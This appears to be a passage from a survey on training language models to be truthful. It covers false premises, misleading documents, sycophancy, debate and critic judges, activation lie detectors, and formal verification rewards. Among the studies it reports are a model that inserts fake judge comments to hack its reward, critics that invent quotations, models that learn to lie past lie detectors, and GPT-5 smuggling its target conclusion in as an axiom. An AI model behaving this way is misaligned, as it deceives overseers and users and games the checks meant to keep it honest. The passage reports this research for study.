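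The score measures whether a model corrects the false premise, and a reply can be true without doing so. Only GPT-5 corrected the premise about transplants, but a reply that only names the surgeon who performed the first heart transplant still answers the question correctly. Szelestey and colleagues also checked the individual claims in Qwen3-30B's replies, which contained an average of 7.70 correct claims when the question had a false premise and 7.65 when it didn't. Ignoring a false premise therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more falsehoods, although the user may go on believing the premise.

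All 400 questions open with "As we know" because an earlier study had found that models accept false premises more often when the wording is confident. Sakib, Das and Ahmed (2025), in *Battling Misinformation*, compared "As we know" with "I think" on eight small open models. Six accepted more false premises after "As we know"; LLaVA, for example, accepted 67%, compared with 49% after "I think". *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* cites a 2024 study that found a similar pattern in health questions.

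The other two models showed the opposite pattern, accepting more false premises when the phrasing was less confident. Phi 3 accepted 53% after "As we know", 92% after "I think" and 94% after "I guess". For Llama 3.1, the rates were 5%, 8% and 10%. Since *AdversaRiskQA* uses only the confident phrase, it can't show which pattern larger models follow.

Some of the premises in the earlier study are also debatable. All eight models accepted that the Sistine Chapel is in Rome, though it is in Vatican City, which Rome surrounds. Seven accepted that the Amazon is the longest river, a claim some sources support. Training a model to reject such premises could teach it to contradict people who are right.

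### Rejecting true premises as well

*AdversaRiskQA* and the study by Sakib and colleagues measure models' weakness against false premises but don't train models to overcome it. Their scores also don't penalise disputing true premises, so a model that disputed every premise would get a perfect score.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested methods for catching false premises on questions with true premises as well as questions with false ones. The methods included special prompts, further training, and systems that extract and check each assumption in a question. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false premises also "corrected" more true ones. This held for several small open models and for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

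The main cause was the fact-checking step, which tended to reject any premise it couldn't confirm. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of false premises about facts from a database but accepted only 76% of true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of false premises but accepted only 31% of true ones.

False premises are also rarer in everyday use than in most tests. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found false premises in about 13. At that rate, 1,000 questions with one premise each would contain 130 false premises and 870 true ones. If Gemini did as well on these as it did on the database facts, it would object to about 122 of the false premises and 206 of the true ones, so about 63% of its objections would be wrong.

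When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by this 13% rate, answering directly without a special check for false premises scored best. They counted a missed false premise and a needless correction as equally bad. That seems reasonable for trivia, but correcting a patient's dangerous misconception about cancer treatment may be worth making several needless corrections. Patients may also hold more false beliefs about medicine than the sample of general questions suggests.

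### Choosing the most misleading document

Researchers have done more training against misleading documents than against false premises. An influential early method came from Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*. For each question, they started with a passage that contains the answer and prepared three passages to add to it:

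- a passage on the same subject that lacks the answer
- an unrelated passage, retrieved for a different question
- a passage that had contained the answer, with a wrong answer substituted for it

This gives four versions of each question, one with the correct passage alone and three with an added passage. At each training step, the program calculates the model's loss on the right answer for all four. It then uses the largest loss, L_max, and the smallest, L_min, to update the model:

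loss = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²

If the four losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2, the result is 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.0² = 1.3. The first term trains the model on the version that currently has the highest loss, and the second penalises uneven performance across versions. The model also learns to recognise which kind of passage it has received. Unlike the open-ended search in the general training loop, this adversary only chooses among four prepared inputs, so it takes little compute but can't discover a new kind of misleading document.

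Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The table gives the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference answer:

| Training | Correct passage only | With an unrelated passage | With a related passage | With a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 42.9% | 39.7% | 38.4% |
| Correct passages only | 74.0% | 72.7% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| All four versions, without selection | 80.2% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
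| Adaptive adversarial training | 83.1% | 82.7% | 81.0% | 82.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training on varied passages. The full adversarial method scored an average of 2.5 points higher than training on all four versions. The test also used misleading passages created the same way as those in training.

*Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) later used ordinary search results instead, and found that the adversarial method did no better than training on a randomly chosen search result for each question. The adversarial method scored 40.6% against 41.1% for random selection on Llama 2 7B, and 44.3% against 48.3% on the newer Llama 3 8B. Another method, which evens out the losses across different retrieval conditions, scored highest on the older model at 46.7% but fell below random selection on the newer one. Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit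 less from elaborate training of this kind. The adversarial method may still help against planted falsehoods, which ordinary search results rarely contain.

### Distractors that differ in a name or date

*PrismRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) made the misleading passages harder to spot. To create a distractor, a language model takes a passage that answers a question and changes the important names, places or dates. It also makes the question more open-ended, so that either passage could supply a plausible answer. For the question "Who won the marathon?", the original passage might report this year's race in the user's city and the distractor a similar race in another city, so the model being trained has to use the user's location to choose between them. The method keeps only distractors that a language model rates at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

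Meta's researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 2,589 such examples and 7,753 examples of planning and reasoning about documents. The model's average net score (right answers minus wrong ones) across 12 question sets rose from 78.4 to 83.8.

On the largest collection, the two kinds of training together reduced wrong answers from 24.9% to 22.9%. One kind alone reduced them to 23.2%, so adding the other barely reduced errors further. Kachuee and colleagues had removed questions with false premises from this collection, so the result doesn't show whether the training helps with such questions.

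The model also got worse on some collections. On questions about financial reports, its score fell from 83 to 71, and wrong answers rose from 6% to 10%. This collection had only 100 questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a developer building a financial chatbot would need to investigate it.

### The same question in different words

The August 2026 attacks by Sharma and colleagues reworded questions about a fixed document. A language-model judge accepted a new wording only if it and the original question implied each other. Two people checked 150 examples and mostly agreed with the judge's verdicts.

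Vulnerability varied between commercial models. The strongest rewording attack on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded in 51% of cases on financial documents, compared with 16% for the same attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

Another attack appended at most three tokens to the question and left its wording unchanged. On financial documents, this made Llama 3.1 8B unfaithful in 64% of the cases it had previously handled faithfully. However, in a third of the successful attacks of this kind across the open models, the model refused or hedged. The share was 56% for the version of *SECA*'s search that Sharma and colleagues used on those models, because that search looked for rewordings that made the reply "Unable to answer" more likely. Commercial models most often failed by reasoning incorrectly from the document.

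Small edits to a question can also change how confident a model says it is. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 on questions altered with synonyms and typing errors. The attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers too. Common defences mostly failed or made the problem worse.

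Neither study trained a model to resist its attacks. In principle, sensitivity to rewording should be the easiest of these weaknesses to train against, because every true rewording has the same correct answer as the original question. The main danger, as in certified training, is that the model learns a mistake when an edit changes the meaning, as swapping "wine" for "water" might in the question about painkillers.

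### When the unexpected claim is true

Suppose a company replaced its chief executive last week. An old article names the previous one and a new article names the successor. To a model whose training data ended last year, the new article looks like one of the passages into which Fang and colleagues inserted a wrong answer, because both contain an unfamiliar name in a familiar text. Their training always rewards the original answer, so it could teach a model to distrust news. Their test also treats the original answer as correct, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

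The same conflict arises when a user disagrees with a model. When a model defers to a user's false belief, researchers call it factual sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy is part of a model's general tendency to revise its answers in light of new information. They gave models questions, each with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. Half of the suggestions were correct.

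| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also far less willing to accept suggestions from sources such as experts and textbooks, including correct ones. Comparing two models can't show why, since Opus 5 may simply have been more confident in its answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore also instructed individual models to resist users' mistaken claims. This made the models less likely to accept suggestions from reliable sources too, even though the instructions mentioned only users.

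They found further evidence inside two small open models. Using only examples of sycophancy, they identified 1,000 of each model's billions of weights that supported the behaviour, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed about the same, but the models also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources. When they repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. Sycophancy and accepting true corrections thus seem to depend partly on the same weights, at least in these models.

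### Measuring both errors

A simple calculation shows why a test of resistance alone can be misleading. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly, and someone then contradicts every answer. They suggest a false answer when the model was right and the true answer when it was wrong. If the model abandons right answers at a rate r and accepts true corrections at a rate k, then

final accuracy = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × k

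On familiar facts, the model's initial accuracy, p, might be 0.9. A model that never changes its answer then ends with 90% correct, and one that always does ends with 10%, so a test made up of familiar facts favors models that keep their answers. On recent events, p might be 0.3, and the results would be 30% and 70%. If p is 0.5, a model that accepts true and false suggestions equally often ends at 50%, however often it changes its answer. It can do better only by accepting true suggestions more often than false ones.

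In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to resist persuasion towards wrong answers and accept persuasion towards correct ones. They had two small models argue about trivia questions with known answers, and generated several replies at each turn. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for every correct answer later in the conversations that followed from it. Training favoured the reply with more points. They used equal numbers of examples in which the model should resist and in which it should give way, and compared this with training on only one kind.

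The results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Correct before a challenge | Correct after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

When challenged with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the model trained only to resist showed almost no change in accuracy, but it was much less accurate to begin with, and its results varied widely between runs. The model trained on both kinds of example was somewhat easier to misinform but kept its original accuracy.

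These two tests measure only resistance. A third test required the model to keep a right answer in half of the cases and accept a correction in the other half. Training on a balance of both raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. Training only to resist made models reject true corrections too.

This is good evidence that training can reduce both errors, at least on trivia. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the trained models changed their answer when they assigned the alternative a high probability and their own answer a low one. That works when the model has partly learned the right answer, but it is less likely to work for the new chief executive, to whose name the model has no basis for assigning a high probability.

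Letting a model reason at length before it answers may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the right answers that models abandon and the wrong ones they correct, and finds that the balance depends on how much they are allowed to write before answering. Even a challenge that contains no new information can prompt a model to correct itself if the model has enough room to reason.

Another approach, described in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), needs no further training. The model classifies parts of its input as pressure from the user or relevant information, and the method then reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. The paper also includes a test that presents a user's opinion alongside information supporting a different answer. It shows whether a model follows the user, follows the information or keeps its own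 answer regardless.

This training is difficult because a user can present pressure as evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that models were especially likely to adopt a false answer when a lookup tool returned it. Most models were nearly as likely to adopt it when a user merely claimed the tool had returned it.

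## Who decides what is true during training

Researchers could reward a model for accepting true corrections on trivia because they already had the right answers. For most of what people ask a chatbot, nobody has a list of right answers. A person or a program has to judge each answer during training, and the model learns to write whatever that judge approves. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the model learns to exploit them.

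### What a mistaken label teaches

Chatbots learn partly from human ratings, through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. People can't score every answer, so developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and use it for most of the scoring.

Suppose a model can answer a question about a medicine in two ways. One answer is correct and admits some uncertainty, and 70% of raters approve of it. The other is wrong but confident, with a plausible explanation, and 80% approve of it. Training on these ratings will keep making the wrong answer more likely for as long as raters prefer it. The model may also carry the confident style over to other questions.

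Random mistakes by raters do much less damage than mistakes that follow a pattern. If raters misjudge one answer in ten at random, correct answers still get approval 90% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so training favours the truth. One harmful pattern is a preference for answers that agree with the rater. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that aimed to please users even by making false statements.

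Approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the rejection only withholds a reward (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

Raters make more mistakes as questions get harder. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) set the goal of using language models to answer factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, such as which molecules might treat a new disease. Bowman's colleagues had written a test of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts from other fields did poorly on it, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. If these experts had to rate a model's answers, they would have to judge mostly by how convincing the answers sounded. Training also removes the falsehoods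 that raters notice, so the ones that remain are increasingly those that raters miss.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges which is right. In Bowman's version, a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives A's debater a small reward and B's debater a small penalty. Debaters have to support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or a program to run. A judge who couldn't find an error alone may still recognise it when the other debater points it out, so a debater who lies risks losing.

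Bowman reported an early test of debate with people in every role. The questions were about long stories that only the debaters could read, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges eventually reached about 84% accuracy, roughly ten percentage points higher than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. The debaters came largely from a university debating team and practised for months, yet judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

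Elasky and colleagues recount two 2024 experiments with language models. Debate helped when the debaters had evidence that the judge couldn't see, but had weak or no effect when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit in the first case may therefore have come from debaters quoting the missing evidence, not from the judge reasoning better.

More recent evidence suggests that debate helps human judges more than model judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised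 human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Debate raised accuracy substantially, but each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report a benefit on related claims that the judges had not seen debated, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

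Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. Voting and discussion among several models brought no significant improvement. In panels made up of copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in more diverse panels.

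These results matter for training because a developer needs far more verdicts than people can give, so models would have to do most of the judging. The debaters in this experiment were also only instructed to persuade. Debaters trained for thousands of rounds against one judge would probably be much better at exploiting its weaknesses.

Debate may not settle some questions even with a careful human judge. Bowman noted that this form of debate fails if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any person to follow. People may also have blind spots that practice can't remove, and a debater trained to win would be rewarded for finding them.

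### One model answers and another looks for the flaw

A simpler form of debate drops the assigned sides. One model answers a question, a critic agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and compared it with letting the first model defend its answer without a critic. Their score gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones.

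| Task | Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |

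In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving incorrect answers is the mistake that does the most harm in training. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule, but a developer could easily check both conditions before relying on a critic.

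Prover-verifier games also train the judge. A prover writes solutions, and a small verifier, acting as the judge, learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. In a 2024 version by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, the prover also practises writing wrong solutions that fool the verifier, and the verifier then trains on them, which makes this a form of adversarial training that targets the judge. However, Elasky and colleagues note that the games aim to make reasoning easy to follow, which is different from making the conclusion true. The verifier also needs to learn from problems with known answers.

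The best evidence on training with a critic comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution and was kept fixed during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

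They first trained the model without a critic. Its score from the judge kept rising, but its actual accuracy eventually fell, a pattern called reward hacking. The model had learned to insert comments that looked as though the judge or a critic had written them. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

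Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play both writer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the writer got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. It was more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

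But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the writer had misread the problem. Adding a rebuttal from the writer made up for much of the judge's weakness.

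Instructing the critic to be honest made little difference. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

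Objections are easier to judge in mathematics, because a judge can follow an objection to a calculation line by line. An objection to the date of a treaty usually depends on a source, and the judge has to decide whether to trust that source. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones on subjects without clear right answers.

### Detectors that read internal activations

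A persuasive answer can fool a judge who reads only the text. A lie detector for language models instead uses the model's activations. Developers train it to distinguish between activations from truthful and deceptive answers. If the model internally represents that it is saying something false, the detector may flag this even when the judge doesn't know the right answer.

The model may learn to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, FAR.AI, 2025) tested this with about 65,000 artificial conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, an entertainment app has accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it.

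Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. They assumed that raters like lies they don't notice, so an undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without trying to evade it can expect

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

points per reply. This is more than the 1 point for honesty only if t is below one third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be good enough, provided the model doesn't learn which lies get through.

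Some models learned to lie without setting off the detector. When the detector caught 60–70% of lies, models that generated and tested their own replies during training ended up lying more than 85% of the time, mostly undetected. When it caught more than 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Models that learned only from fixed pairs of replies lied much less often than the others when the detector was weak.

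Training therefore led to honesty when the detector caught nearly all lies, when the model had little chance to try new kinds of reply, and when training kept it close to an honest starting point. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the same conditions would be enough for much larger models. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) also found both evasion and honesty in a more realistic programming task. Models were honest when the penalty was strong enough and training kept them close to the original model.

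Even a perfect lie detector would miss a wrong date that the model represents as right, because it would test honesty rather than truth. Cundy and Gleave counted a reply as deceptive if it contradicted information in the conversation, so they didn't need to check facts about the outside world.

A detector can instead learn to predict factual errors, if someone supplies the labels. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They then trained small programs called probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the result. The researchers used these scores to train Gemma.

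The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 points of this came from Gemma generating fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from the corrected and retracted claims themselves. Without these corrections, Gemma generated about as many claims as before, so it had not simply learned to generate fewer.

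The probes were also about 90 times cheaper than asking Gemini for each verdict. But Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to create the training labels and to measure the results. They also checked its verdicts by hand, but the probes could still learn a mistake that Gemini makes consistently, and the evaluation could then miss it.

### Using a proof checker as the reward

A solver's verdict doesn't depend on how confident or long an answer is, which makes solvers attractive for judging answers. Developers can use a solver to check each reasoning step and train the model to avoid the steps that fail. Using formal verification this way resembles adversarial training, except that the solver only checks answers the model has already given and doesn't search for questions that would cause new failures.

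VeriCoT, the checker built by Feng and colleagues, translates each reasoning step into logic and has a language model supply missing premises. If the symbols defined so far can't express a step, the language model defines new ones, such as a function that gives a person's age in a given year, and tries again up to three times. VeriCoT also discards any proposed premise that conflicts with earlier statements.

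Suppose a model writes that a child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies for a benefit, and the source document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. VeriCoT translates this broader rule into a premise, and the solver confirms that the model's statement follows. If the document contained no such rule, VeriCoT would label the step "ungrounded". The other two types of failure are steps that contradict an earlier statement and steps that VeriCoT cannot translate.

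Feng and colleagues used these verdicts in two ways. First, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to revise any reasoning that had failed. The table shows the results when the feedback came from the solver without a separate check of the premises:

| Questions | Reasoning that passed, before and after | Correct final answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, logic puzzles | 45.2% → 60.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
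| Tax-law questions from LegalBench | 15.2% → 25.2% | 80.0% → 81.4% |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 25.3% → 33.4% | 81.4% → 82.0% |

Much more of the reasoning passed, but the final answers were hardly more accurate overall, and slightly less accurate on the logic puzzles. The rising pass rate would therefore be a misleading measure of truth, though better-supported reasoning is still useful to someone who needs to inspect it, such as a lawyer.

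Second, they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Claude's reasoning. One version learned from randomly chosen examples and another only from examples that had passed VeriCoT. A third version then also learned from pairs of attempts at the same question, one that had passed and one that had failed. Feng and colleagues report this training for ProofWriter and BioASQ but not for LegalBench.

| Training | ProofWriter: correct | ProofWriter: passed | BioASQ: correct | BioASQ: passed |
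|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 21.8% | 77.4% | 22.8% |
| Random examples | 47.3% | 24.6% | 78.5% | 22.9% |
| Examples that passed | 51.1% | 23.2% | 79.7% | 22.9% |
| Examples that passed, then pairs | 51.8% | 27.8% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

Choosing examples that had passed the check, rather than choosing at random, raised accuracy by 3.8 points on logic puzzles and 1.2 points on biomedicine. The gains are modest but useful, because the method needs no answer key. Training on pairs mostly taught the model to pass the check. The pass rate rose by about four points on each collection, while accuracy rose by 0.7 points on one and fell by 0.3 points on the other.

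The examples that passed VeriCoT also had to pass a check of their premises by a language model acting as a judge. On the biomedical questions, the judge rated 13% of the premises attributed to a source document as unsupported by that document. If the judge accepts a false claim about a drug, valid reasoning from that claim passes too, and training teaches the model being trained to repeat the claim.

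*LogicTrack* builds the judgement of premises directly into its reward. For each step, it calculates

reward = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × verdict

where λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. The verdict is 1 if the solver proves the step, 0 if it disproves the step or can't read the formula, and something in between if it can't decide. Grounding is 1 only if the assumptions are consistent and each one comes from the given facts or is acceptable common sense. A step can't borrow an assumption from the question it is trying to answer, which would let a model assume its own conclusion.

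VeriCoT waits until the reasoning is complete, but *LogicTrack* checks each step as the model writes it. If the reward is too low, the model goes back and tries that step again. Tests on tax-law questions compared the two parts of the reward:

| Reward | GPT-4o-mini: correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 60.3% | 52.9% |
| Grounding only | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| Solver's verdict only | 73.2% | 62.5% |
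| Both | 73.2% | 63.6% |

Checking the assumptions improved GPT-4o-mini's answers almost as much as the solver did, and Llama's slightly more. The solver mainly made more of the reasoning provable. With GPT-4o-mini, 37% of steps remained unverified when the reward used only grounding, compared with 11% when it also used the solver.

*LogicTrack* also turned failed steps and their corrections into about 6,000 training examples, with a marker between them that signals the model to go back. Training on these examples raised Llama's average accuracy across eight test collections from about 57% to 68%, without a solver when answering. Part of the gain may come from learning the format of the tests, since Llama had previously got only 22% right on a collection with three possible answers, which is worse than guessing.

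### Passing the check with the wrong formula

A model trained on a solver's verdicts could also learn to produce formulas that pass but don't match the original sentences. Models already make translation errors without this incentive, and rewarding formulas that pass might make those errors more common.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. It found no systematic cheating when each model wrote its axioms and proof together. The models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt told them which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

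More problems appeared when translation and proof were separate stages. GPT-5 was supposed to leave the translated axioms unchanged, but it added new ones in 107 of 909 attempts. In more than half of these cases, the new axiom was the conclusion it had been asked to prove. Comparing the axioms from the two stages catches this. DeepSeek-R1 instead tended to mistranslate premises at the start, which this comparison can't detect. In another test, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model checking the translations missed the error.

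Kim and colleagues tested models that had not trained on this checker's verdicts, so their mostly reassuring result for the single-stage method doesn't settle what such training would do. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, did train a translator on a checker's verdicts. It turns engineering requirements, such as "the sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle", into formulas in a logic for describing events over time. Training rewarded formulas that a program could read and that were neither contradictory nor true in every case.

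After training, 86% of its formulas passed these checks, but only 28% meant the same as the reference translation. Training on the checks also made the translations more accurate, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. Without that training, the share with the right meaning was more than 30% lower in relative terms. The gap exists because the reward doesn't depend on whether the formula matches the sentence, so a well-formed rule about the wrong sensor gets full reward.

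A developer can check whether each Lean statement matches the original problem, but this usually requires another language model. *JURY-RL* (2026), which bases its rewards on Lean proofs, uses a language model for this check. If the checking model overlooks a missing condition, the model being trained can earn a reward for proving the wrong theorem.

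## Mathematical limits on answering without error

Developers can correct many faults in training one at a time. The theorems cited as proof that they can't correct them all, and that language models will always hallucinate, depend on assumptions. Some of these assumptions don't hold for a chatbot that can look things up or decline to answer.

### Facts that follow no pattern

If a model has never read someone's birthday, it can't work out the date from other facts, and a guess will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate from cases like this. They call such facts arbitrary and give what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday as another example.

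The proof first estimates how often new text will contain a fact that is missing from the training data. This rate is roughly the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once, many others are probably missing from the data.

The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that it generates each kind of statement about as often as real text contains it. Training on next-token prediction pushes a model towards this. Real text keeps stating new facts, so a calibrated model must also generate new statements, and nearly all the plausible new statements about birthdays or lunches are false. The result is:

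hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − small terms

The theorem assumes error-free training data and a model that writes without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no separate notion of truth, because a "fact" is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

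### What the birthday example means

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem itself is slightly weaker. With N training examples, it holds with probability at least 99% that

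error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by N, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose the data gives 50 people's birthdays once each and another 50 people's nine times each. Half of the people appear only once, but they account for 50 of the 500 mentions, so s is 10%. The unavoidable errors concern people who don't appear in the data at all, and s estimates how often questions about them will come up. The model needn't make errors about people who appear once, since it may have memorised their birthdays.

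The bound applies only to a calibrated model. If the training examples answer 95% of questions, a model that always replies "I don't know" has a δ of 0.95, and the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero. Later training often reduces calibration, as it did with GPT-4. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

The theorem also does not account for every common hallucination. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other works, so few should be singletons. Yet models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

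### Telling valid statements from errors

OpenAI published a more general bound in September 2025, which covers errors of this kind too. It turns the language model into a classifier that has to tell valid statements from errors. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn at random from a set E of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. If V is the set of valid statements, then

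error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, while the language model generates any error the classifier accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. For valid statements that the classifier rejects, the proof relies on calibration, which requires the model to give its low-probability statements about the same total probability as they have in real text. When errors vastly outnumber valid statements, most of that probability goes to errors.

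If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the other terms are negligible, the model errs at least 20% of the time. The classifier may fail because a fact follows no pattern or because the model is badly suited to the task. An old-fashioned model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind". Given equal numbers of sentences about "she" and "he", it gets at least half wrong.

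The bound explains well where errors come from, but a better model can remove this second kind. DeepSeek's V3 model answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

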